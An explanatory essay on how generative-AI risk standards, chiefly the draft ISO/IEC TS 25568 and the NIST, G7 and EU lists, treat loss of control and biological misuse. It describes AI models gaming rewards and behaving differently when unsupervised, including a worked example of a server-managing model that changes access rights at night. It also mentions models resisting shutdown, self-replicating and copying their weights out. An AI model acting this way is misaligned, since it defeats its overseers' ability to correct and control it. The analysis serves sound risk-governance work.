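# Should generative-AI risk standards name loss of control and bioterrorism?

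## What a risk standard is, and what naming a risk means in it

A generative-AI risk standard is a document, agreed within a standards body, that guides organisations in identifying, analysing and treating the risks of systems that generate text, images, code or other content. Many of these risks, such as wrong answers, biased output, leaked personal data and weak security, are familiar from other software. Two far more serious risks are that people might lose control of an AI system and that someone might use one to make a biological weapon. The drafting committee can name each of these two risks separately in the text, so that users of the standard must consider it, or it can rely on a general instruction to identify risks and trust users to find them. This choice is practical because ISO/IEC TS 25568, the draft international guidance on generative-AI risks, was at committee-draft stage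 in May 2026.

Loss of control means a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it, although official texts define the term differently. One example is a system that keeps copying itself to new servers while its operators try to shut it down. A chatbot that insults a customer would not qualify, since its operator can switch it off. Biological misuse is the use of an AI system to help develop, acquire or release a harmful biological agent, and bioterrorism is biological misuse by terrorists. Most official lists put biological misuse under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available tools, such as web search. A model gives little uplift if it repeats a protocol any student could find in a library, but it may give a good deal if it works out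 why the student's cultures keep dying.

### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. Information technology concerns both, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1. The committee has 35 participating countries, 65 observers and over 4,500 experts, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology* from ANSI, the American national standards body. ANSI provides the secretariat for both JTC 1 and its AI subcommittee, SC 42, which ISO dates to 2017. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study by Roberts and Ziosi based on interviews with 50 AI-standards experts, puts SC 42's membership at 45 participating and 25 observing countries.

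Each country has one vote, and companies and individuals have none. The Directives for all ISO and IEC technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026) require participating members to vote on every formal question, while observing members receive the documents and may comment. National bodies appoint the experts in the working groups that write the drafts, but those experts act in a personal capacity. Each national body has a mirror committee that follows the international work and votes on it. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, Hallensleben (2025), writing as chair of the European AI standards committee, counts more than 50 countries with such committees.

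Each country has one vote, but countries' influence is uneven. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies place experts in several national committees at once, and that members from the Global South often abstain because they lack people to follow the work. They also said that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent. This absence matters for loss of control and bioterrorism because much of the hands-on testing for these risks happens inside companies that have had little presence in the committees.

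### From proposal to publication

A new International Standard starts as a proposal. To be accepted, it needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members voting, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a working draft and revises it until its members agree. This becomes the committee draft, which goes to all committee members for comment for eight weeks by default and sixteen at most. ISO/IEC call this the principal stage for taking national comments into account, and the committee has to respond to every comment. If the comments show real disagreement, another committee draft follows.

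This stage ends with consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition, so a good deal depends on its judgment. Objectors have a right to a hearing and an appeal, but no veto. In case of doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter. A single country therefore cannot block an entry on loss of control or force one in.

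Every national body, including those outside the committee, can then vote on two drafts. Voting lasts twelve weeks for the enquiry draft and six for the final draft. Each draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. No further technical changes are allowed in the final draft. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though an International Standard can have one extension of up to a year.

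A Technical Specification has fewer required stages than an International Standard. ISO publishes one when a subject is still under technical development or when immediate agreement on an International Standard is out of reach. It is meant for immediate use and may later become a full standard. It skips the enquiry stage. Only a working draft and one eight-week ballot are required, and the committee stage is optional. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it, with no worldwide vote and no one-quarter limit on votes against. The committee must review a first edition within five years.

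Adding a named risk to a Technical Specification, or removing one, is easiest at the committee draft stage, if there is one, because a technical change after the ballot means a second ballot. ISO's stage codes show where a document stands: 30.00 means the committee draft has been registered, 30.60 means the comment period has closed, and 30.99 means the committee has approved the draft to go forward.

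### How voluntary guidance reaches law, audits and contracts

Nobody has to follow an ISO standard merely because ISO published it. The force comes from other people who borrow the text.

Governments are the most important borrowers of standards. In the European Union, legislation on products states broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. When the European Commission accepts a standard as sufficient for a law, it officially publishes the reference. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the law, which Hallensleben explains as a "presumption of conformity". A company may ignore the standard, but it loses that legal certainty. National adoption is a weaker but more common kind of borrowing. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024) is ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, which the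 European standards organisations adopted without modification. The standards bodies of 34 countries had to give it national status by August 2024. In India, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024) reproduces another international AI text, ISO/IEC 42001, without deviations. Through its trade rules, the World Trade Organization also encourages its members to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, although the exceptions are broad.

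A European or Indian edition of a standard is still voluntary and does not by itself create a presumption of conformity. Roberts and Ziosi note that the European standards for the AI Act will adopt some ISO/IEC texts directly, but that reviewers found the international texts inadequate for the Act in other areas.

Auditors also draw on standards. ISO says its general risk-management standard cannot be used for certification, but recommends it as guidance for internal and external audit programmes. Customers can write a standard into a contract or demand a certificate from a supplier. But Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that uptake of international AI standards is generally low, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions, and that few single buyers can dictate terms because general-purpose models have customers in so many industries. Naming a risk in a Technical Specification is therefore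 likely to change conduct mainly where a regulator, an auditor or a large customer adopts the list.

### The risk-management process

The general standard is ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, a short set of guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk. ISO/IEC 23894 follows it clause by clause and adds material on AI where its drafters thought AI needed it. Under many headings, the only text is a one-sentence statement that the ISO 31000 guidance applies. An invented company that sells an AI assistant to biology laboratories can illustrate the five working steps of the process.

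1. Scope, context and criteria. The company decides which systems and uses it is looking at, whose interests count, and how much risk it will accept. ISO/IEC 23894 adds an inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI. A good deal can go missing here. If the scope is "use by paying laboratories", a stolen account lies outside it from the start.

2. Identification. The company looks for risk sources, the events they could lead to, the consequences of those events and the controls already in place. A risk source, in ISO's vocabulary, is anything that could create risk, either by itself or together with other things. The assistant's detailed knowledge of pathogens is one. The event might be a user who asks for help in growing a dangerous one, the consequence an outbreak. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, such as a filter that refuses the request. The word has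 nothing to do with control over an AI system, which makes for some confusing sentences in this field.

3. Analysis. The company estimates how likely the consequences are and how bad they would be.

4. Evaluation. It compares the result with the criteria from the first step and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

5. Treatment. It chooses measures and carries them out, then checks what risk remains. Treatment in ISO 31000 is a wide term. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out, it includes options that do nothing to reduce harm, such as passing the risk to someone else or accepting it.

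Consultation with the people concerned, monitoring and record-keeping run alongside all five steps. Naming a risk matters because the steps feed one another. A risk that nobody writes down at the second step gets no estimate at the third and no treatment at the fifth. ISO/IEC 23894 supports the second step with one annex of common AI-related objectives and another of common risk sources. Both are "informative", meaning that they offer guidance but impose no requirements. Ziosi and colleagues add that the existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems, built for one task, and were largely drafted before the arrival of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems built on them.

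ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like the well-known ones for quality and information security. An organisation that adopts it must meet its requirements, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. According to a comparison by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with its own framework, the final draft has separate clauses on AI risk assessment, AI risk treatment and AI system impact assessment. An impact assessment covers a system's possible effects on individuals, groups and society, regardless of its effects on the organisation. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) gives guidance on carrying one out and fitting it into risk management.

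An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 also gives example risk sources. The contents page of the Australian edition, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), lists them under seven headings: complexity of environment, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, machine learning, hardware, system life cycle, and technology readiness. No heading names loss of control or biological misuse. "Level of automation" is the closest to loss of control, and two of the annex's objectives, safety and security, are broad enough to cover either risk if a user thinks of it.

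### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives can be of any kind.

Safety engineers use a different definition of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which drafters know as Guide 51, is a guide for committees on how to write safety into standards. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm covers injury to people, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment, regardless of whose health or property it is.

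Suppose the company with the laboratory assistant estimates a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year that a user causes an outbreak with the assistant's help, and expects such an outbreak to kill a thousand people, none of them customers. Suppose also that the link to the company would be hard to prove, so the worst lawsuit would cost it five million euros. If the company's objectives are revenue, uptime and compliance with the law, its expected loss is five hundred euros a year, which would barely merit an entry in its risk register. Under Guide 51, the risk is a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of a thousand deaths, regardless of the size of the lawsuit.

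A company using ISO 31000 can therefore leave the harm out, but it need not. If it adopts public safety as one of its objectives, the thousand deaths count. ISO also defines a stakeholder to include anyone a decision can affect, and ISO/IEC 23894 warns that the people affected by AI systems can "extend to other parts of a society". It adds that standards differ on the meaning of "risk" and that this often causes confusion. Still, under ISO 31000 the organisation chooses whether to count harm to outsiders, whereas Guide 51 includes it from the start. For that reason, Ziosi and colleagues keep the ISO 31000 structure for frontier AI but give Guide 51 priority on content. ISO 31000 is under revision, and comments on the committee draft of a third edition closed on 1 March 2026.

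Guide 51 does not fit the two risks perfectly either. If an AI system escapes its operators' control but injures nobody, it has caused no harm in the Guide's sense. The loss of control is a hazardous event, meaning one that *can* cause harm, and the analyst still has to say what injury would follow and how likely it is. For biological misuse, the relevant term is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Guide 51 tells drafters to consider. It means use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, and the usual example is a customer standing on a chair. Whether a terrorist's plan counts as readily predictable behaviour is debatable.

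Guide 51 is more helpful on drafting, and its advice covers Technical Specifications as well as full standards. According to ISO/IEC, the critical issue for drafters is who does the risk assessment. The committee can assess specific, known hazards itself, or it can leave readers to assess the hazards they identify. The guide advises drafters to consider listing known hazards common to the product, for instance in an annex. A note in the guide warns that the absence of an incident history "does not necessarily imply a low risk". All of this is advice, so a committee that decides against a list has not broken a rule.

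### Four strengths of naming

Naming a risk means listing it under its own label in a standard, so that users must consider it. The label can carry very different weight, and people who argue over whether to "include" a risk often have different weights in mind. It helps to distinguish four of them, illustrated here with biological misuse.

1. An example in an introduction. The opening pages mention that people could misuse generative AI to make biological weapons, and the body of the text never returns to it. A reader learns that the drafters thought of the risk. An auditor has nothing to check.

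2. An entry in a list of objectives or risk sources. Biological misuse has a line of its own in an annex, perhaps with a sentence of description. Anyone who works through the list must at least decide whether the entry applies and, if they keep proper records, write the answer down. For a company that makes a tool for summarising invoices this takes a minute.

3. A category with its own analysis and controls. The text explains how the misuse could come about, which systems it concerns and how to estimate the uplift, and it sets out measures such as tests before release, filters or limits on access. Users now have something to do as well as something to consider, and the committee needs members who know enough biology to write it.

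4. A requirement with a threshold. The text lays down a result that a system must reach, or a level of capability beyond which the developer must take certain measures. Guide 51 has a plain model for this in machinery, a required stopping distance for a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. The counterpart for biological misuse would be a maximum uplift on an agreed test, and it would be worth little without a test on which two laboratories could be expected to get the same answer.

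A Technical Specification may contain normative provisions, so the committee could in principle use any of the four strengths, although a text written purely as guidance would normally stop at the third. The strengths differ in how much harm a mistake can do. An unnecessary line in a list wastes a few minutes of many people's time, while a badly chosen threshold can hold up a harmless product or let a dangerous one through.

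## What the draft ISO/IEC guidance on generative AI says about the two risks

SAC, China's national standards body, proposed ISO/IEC TS 25568 in ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), dated 8 April 2024. SAC nominated Qing An of Alibaba, the company that develops the Qwen models, as project leader. It asked for a Technical Specification on a 24-month track and suggested that WG 3, the SC 42 working group on trustworthiness, write it.

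WG 3 has a roadmapping group that looks for gaps in its standards, partly by comparing them with NIST's AI risk framework. Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, credits this group with developing the proposal. SC 42 then held an internal ballot on whether to launch the project, in which 23 countries voted in favour, 6 voted against and 11 abstained. The reasons for the six votes against are not public. India's mirror committee discussed the proposal on 3 September 2024, sixteen days before the ballot closed. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Minutes, Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024), the committee backed another SC 42 proposal at that meeting, but gave members two days to send in their views on this one and left the final position to be agreed with the chair.

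The formal ballot ran from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. The form, ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), now listed SC 42 as the proposer instead of SAC, but An was still the project leader and the justification had hardly changed. The ballot evidently passed, since DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of work to 12 February 2025 on its project page, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*.

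ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026) was due to reach committee draft by 20 August 2025 and to be published on 20 January 2027. The draft came almost nine months late. The project's catalogue entry shows that it reached stage 30.20, when the committee opens a draft for study and comment, on 8 May 2026. ISO's own project page also lists this as the latest stage. Even a comment period of the maximum sixteen weeks would have ended in late August 2026. But a Technical Specification also needs an eight-week ballot, which SC 42 would have had to open by 25 November 2026 to publish on time. Neither page records a ballot, so publication will probably be late.

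### The public text dates from 2024

Outsiders cannot read the committee draft. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) says all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers to their national standards body.

BSI, the British standards body, posted the proposal's full justification for comment in *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*. Its page for the current project has a title, a committee name and a comment form, but no draft.

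The public has the outline that went with the proposal, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*. The roadmapping group's version is dated 26 June 2024, nearly two years before the committee draft. Claims about what "the draft standard" contains are therefore claims about this outline, unless they come from someone on a committee.

The text has probably changed a good deal since then, because the outline has whole clauses with no text in them, and a working group would be unlikely to send those out for comment still empty. Outsiders cannot tell whether the later drafts name biological misuse or loss of control more clearly, less clearly or not at all, or what the national bodies have said about either risk. The wording of the scope statement did not change from the 2024 proposal to the May 2026 catalogue entry. It mentions neither risk, but it would not prevent the committee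 from adding one.

### The gaps the proposers wanted to fill

The proposers justified a new document by pointing to gaps in two existing ones. They said ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI. They also found its guidance on analysis not detailed enough, because it does not set out the specific consequences of a risk or the factors that affect its likelihood. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, has controls for designing and operating AI systems but none for the risks of generative AI.

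Their remaining complaint was that no existing ISO standard identifies who should address the risks of generative AI. They thought it inefficient to hold a company responsible for a risk at a stage of a system's life when the company cannot control that risk.

The form also compares the project with sixteen existing or planned documents. For security threats, privacy, bias and societal concerns, the proposers intended the new guidance to refer to the separate ISO/IEC text on each subject. None of the sixteen is about CBRN risks. The proposers left out ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems, although it was an obvious candidate for loss of control and Filip lists it among WG 3's own publications for 2024. They also left out the guidance on human oversight that WG 3 was drafting at the time.

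### What the objectives cover

Under ISO's definition of risk, the choice of objectives largely settles which harms count. Clause 5 of ISO's outline has eight of them:

- human autonomy (5.2)
- no catastrophic threat from generated knowledge (5.3)
- avoiding incitement, deception and instigation on a societal scale (5.4)
- accuracy (5.5)
- privacy and copyright (5.6)
- transparency, explainability and accountability (5.7)
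- fairness (5.8)
- security and resilience (5.9)

Users should take these into account according to the nature of the system and its context, and the list is open-ended.

The material closest to loss of control is in clause 5.2, which includes the line "Avoid uncontrollable model autonomy" and gives two examples. The first is deceptive reward hacking, in which a model learns to act differently when people are supervising it, in order to earn higher rewards. The second is "auto-induced distributional shift", in which a model changes the inputs it will receive in future and exploits that ability for undesirable purposes. For example, a chatbot might make its users more anxious because anxious users come back more often. According to the clause, a model may also fail to operate as intended if its goals are misaligned or badly specified.

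These are real concerns in the research on loss of control, but they can arise before control is lost. A model can behave differently under supervision while its operators are still able to switch it off. The clause has no example of a model that resists shutdown, copies itself elsewhere or disables monitoring, and the outline never defines "uncontrollable". "Human autonomy" is also a strange heading, because many readers would expect it to cover people's freedom to make their own decisions and would not look there for loss of control over an AI system.

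Biological misuse comes under clause 5.3, whose full title is "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge". The drafters mark this as a new objective for generative AI. Its three paragraphs cover, in order:

1. ethics and morality, the homogenising effect of AI output, the risk that AI fixes one set of values in place, and obscene, degrading or abusive content;
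2. the safety and stability of society, with "lowering the barrier to access CBRN info" as one example, followed by hacking, malware and phishing;
3. effects on people, such as false information produced at scale and emotional entanglement with an AI system.

The objective's title refers to catastrophe, but most of the risks listed under it are not catastrophic. Phishing is a serious nuisance and obscene content can harm individuals, but neither could kill a hundred thousand people. A company that assesses the objective as a whole will have data on phishing and abusive content but none on biological attacks, so its analysis will tend to focus on the first two. NIST's profile for generative AI uses the same wording, "Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", as a heading, but makes it a separate category from CBRN.

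The word "info" is also narrow. It covers a model that provides a protocol more clearly than one that helps with troubleshooting, which may account for more of the uplift. A company reading the clause could note that the information is already in libraries and conclude in good faith that its product does not lower any barrier.

Each paragraph of clause 5.3 begins "Generated knowledge shall fully consider". ISO reserves "shall" for requirements, but the subject of this sentence is the model's output, which cannot consider anything, so the sentence places no duty on any company, developer or regulator. The wording should be corrected if a later draft has not already done so.

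Clause 5.4 could also confuse a specialist. Its title includes the term "specification gaming", which the outline uses for AI systems that manipulate people, encourage self-harm or make violent recommendations. AI researchers use the term for a system that follows its instructions literally while defeating their purpose, a problem that belongs with the concerns in clause 5.2.

### Risk sources and who has to deal with them

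Table 1 of the outline lists 21 risk sources across eight stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. Table 2 gives the parties for each stage.

Two of the 21 sources of risk concern loss of control, and both belong to design and development. The first is "machine learning algorithm", where the draft warns that emergent capabilities, self-iteration and continuous learning can give a model autonomy that people cannot control. The second is reinforcement learning with human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Here the draft repeats the point about a model that manipulates its rewards and acts differently when unsupervised, and it classes this source as new with generative AI.

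The draft does not list biological misuse as a separate risk source. It would fit most naturally under "malicious use", in the operation category, but that entry describes malware, incitement, deception and instigation. Neither table mentions CBRN. The row on training data covers copyright and privacy but does not mention hazardous biological data.

Table 2 assigns malicious use to the AI provider and to regulators, but not to the developer of the underlying model. The drafters explain in Table 1 that malicious users are hard to manage at the level of the model, so the companies that offer platforms, services or products should manage them. They add that no single party should have to answer for what malicious users do. This makes sense for a hosted service, where the provider can see accounts and block them, but much less for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a user who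 runs it at home has no provider. A developer can also act against biological misuse in ways that no provider can, such as leaving certain data out of the training set.

For the two sources of loss of control, the draft lists as parties the data provider and the developers of the foundation model and of any fine-tuned version. It does not list companies that only operate the system, although they would have to shut it down.

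Table 2 is ambiguous about which stakeholders it lists, and this affects both risks. The heading above the table refers to stakeholders "responsible for risk addressing", while the table's own title refers to stakeholders "facing the risks", which is a different group. The general public would face an outbreak, but the table has no entry for them.

### How strongly the outline names each risk

Neither "bioterrorism" nor "loss of control" appears anywhere in the outline. "Biological" appears only as the B in CBRN, which the drafters never spell out. Their list of abbreviations contains only AI and ML.

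The draft clearly names biological misuse at the weakest of the four strengths, as an example in an introduction. The first of the introduction's nine bullet points on the risks of generative AI is that easy access to knowledge, "e.g., CBRN knowledge, malware", might help malicious users without specialised training. Easy access also makes research more productive, according to the same bullet. The example in clause 5.3 goes partway to the second strength, an entry in a list. It falls short because biological misuse has no entry of its own, and a user can work through every objective and risk source without having to record a decision about it.

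Loss of control, by contrast, is missing from the introduction's nine bullets. It appears later as "uncontrollable model autonomy", which has its own line among the objectives and a description among the risk sources. It therefore reaches the second strength, although the draft doesn't define it.

Neither risk reaches the third strength, a category with its own analysis and controls. Clause 7 has sixteen headings, for assessing the consequences and likelihood of harm under each of the eight objectives, but no text under any of them. Clauses 8, on treatment, and 9, on controls, also have headings but no text. The proposers said the older standards lacked these parts. The draft sets no thresholds, so neither risk reaches the fourth strength.

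People can disagree in good faith about whether the outline "includes" these risks, because it mentions CBRN twice but gives auditors no guidance on what a company should have done about it.

### A novice who asks for help with a biological agent

Suppose a small company offers a general chat assistant built on another firm's model. A user with no laboratory training spends several weeks asking it for help obtaining and growing a dangerous biological agent. If the company had followed the outline before launch, the five working steps of risk management would have gone roughly as follows.

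1. Scope, context and criteria. The guidance applies to organisations of every type and size that develop or use generative AI, so the company is covered. It learns nothing about whether to consider stolen accounts, or users who split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces.

2. Identification. Clause 5.3 tells the company to think about easier access to CBRN information, and the introduction's phrase about users without specialised training fits this user well. Table 1 offers "malicious use" as the risk source. The company has to connect the two itself, since the table's examples are malware and incitement. It then learns from Table 2 that it shares the problem with regulators. If it wants to know what the firm that built the model has done about biology, the table gives it no ground for asking.

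3. Analysis. Clauses 7.3.1 and 7.3.2 are where the company should find out how to estimate the consequences and the likelihood, and both are blank. It does not learn that uplift is the thing to measure, or what to compare the assistant with, or whether to test it on novices or on trained biologists.

4. Evaluation. The outline does not even have a heading for this step. The company must fall back on ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000, under which it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

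5. Treatment. Clauses 8 and 9 are blank. The nearest thing to a control is in Table 1, where the row on data annotation describes training a model to recognise harmful inputs. The drafters put it there because bad annotation is itself a source of risk, and they assign it to the developers, so it is no direct help to a company that bought its model.

A conscientious company would list "CBRN information" in its risk register with an empty column beside it. That is better than omitting the risk, because the entry might prompt someone to hire a biologist or ask the model's developer for test results. But a less conscientious company could list only "phishing" under clause 5.3 and follow the outline equally well.

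### A model that behaves differently when unsupervised

A logistics firm might fine-tune a model to manage its servers. For a month, engineers approve every action, and the model always requests approval before changing anyone's access rights. Then the engineers stop watching at night. The model starts changing access rights without requesting approval, because in training it earned higher scores for finishing tasks quickly and lost points only when a person noticed a broken rule.

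The outline is much better at helping the firm identify this risk than the biological one. Clause 5.2 describes the behaviour almost exactly, and Table 1 traces it to how people train such models. Table 2 also includes the firm among the responsible parties because it developed a fine-tuned model. The table would not include the firm if it had bought the same model ready-made and used it unchanged.

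The outline would give the firm less help in seeing why the setting matters. Most of it is about systems that produce text and images, whereas a model that manages servers can take actions. The outline mentions AI agents once, in the introduction, as one of the applications that generated content can "empower".

This example becomes hard at the analysis stage, where clauses 7.2.1 and 7.2.2 have no text. A company would normally estimate likelihood by running tests and counting failures, but this model passes the tests because a test is a form of supervision. The company needs advice on how to check a system that may behave well only while someone is checking, for instance by comparing its logs from supervised and unsupervised hours. Table 1 lists testing data and the way testing is carried out as risk sources, but its only description of either is that they are the same as in conventional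 AI. That is hard to reconcile with the same table's warning about models that act differently under supervision.

It is also unclear which consequences "uncontrollable model autonomy" covers. If the engineers arrive in the morning, see the changes and revoke the model's access, the incident has lasted one night and given them a useful warning. But if the model has removed their own access rights and they cannot get back in, they have lost control of it, at least for a while. A company would want to treat these outcomes very differently. The term might cover both or only the second, and without a definition the company has to choose.

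The firm would again have to work out how to treat the risk on its own, because clauses 8 and 9 would give it only two headings. The obvious measures are to deny the model the power to change access rights, to keep its logs somewhere it cannot write, and to have a way of shutting it down that does not depend on the servers it manages. An experienced engineer would think of all three, so the firm that most needs to read them in a standard is the one without such an engineer.

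## How official lists in the United States, Europe, China and the G7 treat the two risks

The ISO outline leaves its clauses on analysis and treatment blank, but a committee filling them could start from the several lists of AI risks that governments and standards bodies have published since 2023. Some of these lists are voluntary and some are binding. Most name biological misuse, usually under CBRN. Fewer name loss of control, and most of those that do are written for the few companies that build frontier AI.

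### A category for biological misuse, none for loss of control

The document most similar to ISO/IEC TS 25568 is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, the generative-AI profile that NIST, the US standards agency, published in July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1. Like TS 25568, it is voluntary and meant for organisations of every kind. It sorts the risks into twelve categories, including confabulation (false content that a model presents with confidence) and supply-chain problems. The categories are in alphabetical order, starting with "CBRN Information or Capabilities".

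NIST defines this category as easier access to, or synthesis of, harmful information or design capabilities related to CBRN weapons. It accepts that much of the relevant knowledge is already public, and it sees the risk in a model's ability to synthesize that knowledge for people without scientific training. A company therefore could not dismiss this category by pointing out that the protocols are in libraries, as it could with the ISO outline's "CBRN info". NIST called the category "CBRN Information" in its public draft and added "Capabilities" in the final text. The ISO outline predates the final text by a month, so its narrower wording may come from NIST's draft.

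In this entry, NIST cites studies in which models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered, and notes that an attacker still needs expertise, materials and equipment. It recommends monitoring how far AI tools can assist weapons planning and which data and tools the systems can reach. It also highlights biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on scientific data, because they may help to design new agents in ways that a chatbot cannot.

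The practical advice comes in a long set of tables, where NIST tags each suggested action with the risks it addresses. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* counts more than 200 actions in all, and more than two dozen carry the CBRN tag. An organisation that follows them would:

- write a plan, before developing a highly capable model, for testing it periodically for CBRN capabilities
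- check its training data for CBRN information
- involve national security professionals where a system may raise national security risks
- set minimum thresholds for the decision to release
- verify that the system properly handles requests for help in creating weapons, and test regularly whether users can get round the safeguards
- have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable

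This is naming at the third strength, a category with its own analysis and controls. It falls short of the fourth because NIST advises organisations to set thresholds but does not suggest any. Still, the small company with the chat assistant would get much more from these tables than from the ISO outline. It would have to work out which actions apply to a firm that bought its model, since NIST warns that many will suit developers but not deployers.

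Loss of control is not one of the twelve categories, although some commenters urged NIST to add it. NIST limited the profile to risks with an existing base of empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". The rule is reasonable, but NIST applied it somewhat unevenly. Its discussion of CBRN opens with "In the future" and rests on studies that found little effect. A defender could answer that a null result is still evidence, and that in mid-2024 there were fewer studies of loss of control to cite.

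President Biden's executive order, which commissioned the profile, defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by their potential to lower the barriers to CBRN weapons and to evade human control through deception. NIST quotes this definition in a footnote but ends the quotation just before the part about these dangerous capabilities.

One action in the profile touches on loss of control. It calls for protocols to ensure that people can deactivate a system when necessary. With no better category available, NIST tagged it with information security and the supply chain. The "Human-AI Configuration" category covers people who trust an AI system too much, distrust it too much or grow attached to it, but not loss of control. A company that used the tags to search the tables by risk would find no set of actions for a system that resists being switched off.

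NIST has said that future versions of its generative-AI profile may add risks. In June 2026, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed no version later than July 2024, though it noted that the parent framework from 2023 was under revision. NIST's recent work has been on other documents. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, and in November it released a draft on attacks against what it now calls "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems (NIST, 2026), with comments open until 18 December. Despite the name, the draft is a taxonomy of machine-learning attacks and defences, and it does not revise the generative-AI profile.

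### From the G7 code to the European list

The G7 countries named biological misuse, and one part of loss of control, before NIST did. Their Hiroshima code of conduct, published on 30 October 2023, is a voluntary text for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the first of its eleven actions, organisations commit to devote attention to a list of risks. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks covers the ways AI can make it easier, including for non-state actors, to develop, design, acquire or use weapons. Another entry covers models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

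The entry on self-replication is a poor substitute for loss of control. It would not cover a model that stays on one server and disables its monitoring, but it would cover the harmless and now routine practice of using one model to help train another. Both entries are at the second strength because each has its own line and a brief description but no method for estimating the risk.

The OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7 code in February 2025 and published the first companies' answers that April. Participation is voluntary, and the questions are broad, such as how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, so a company can answer without discussing either risk. The framework makes companies' practices easier to compare, but it does not strengthen the code's wording on any risk.

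The EU's AI Act borrowed wording from the G7 code, although the code is voluntary. Recital 110 of the Act refers to risks that "international approaches" have identified, and it repeats the G7 phrases on lower barriers to entry and on self-replicating models almost word for word. It also mentions unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent. The EU's Code of Practice then cited this recital as part of the basis for its own list. A committee that drafts a voluntary international text, as SC 42 is doing, may therefore be writing language that legislators will borrow.

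The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and warned that the threshold could take in hundreds of models within a few years.

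The chapter specifies four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The drafters settled on these four after disputes over how to rank the risks. The CBRN entry is broader than bioterrorism because it covers accidents as well as attacks, including an accident in a legitimate laboratory. A model can add to the risk by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the impact they could achieve.

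The chapter defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of this risk, including misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. Because the definition is based on what people can no longer do, a model could meet it before injuring anyone. A recital softens this a little, since it requires signatories to interpret the list, in cases of doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm. Guide 51 also defines risk in those terms.

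### What a place on the European list requires

For most systemic risks, a provider draws up its own list of candidates, based on five broad types such as risks to public health and public security. It then analyses them to decide which ones its model poses. But providers "must always assess" the four specified risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

1. The provider develops scenarios in which the risk could materialise.

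2. It gathers information from outside the model, for instance from literature reviews and interviews with experts. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, of which human uplift studies are one example. It then traces the pathways to harm and estimates their probability and severity.

3. It defines measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It has no such choice with the four specified risks. It must also estimate when it expects one of its models to pass the highest tier reached so far.

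4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate what the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable, which can mean adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. It then repeats the assessment.

5. Before placing the model on the market, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

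The same steps apply to loss of control, which also affects the chapter's security rules. Signatories have to guard against their own models much as they guard against disgruntled employees, because the chapter defines insider threats to include hostile operations by AI models. It gives the example of a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage.

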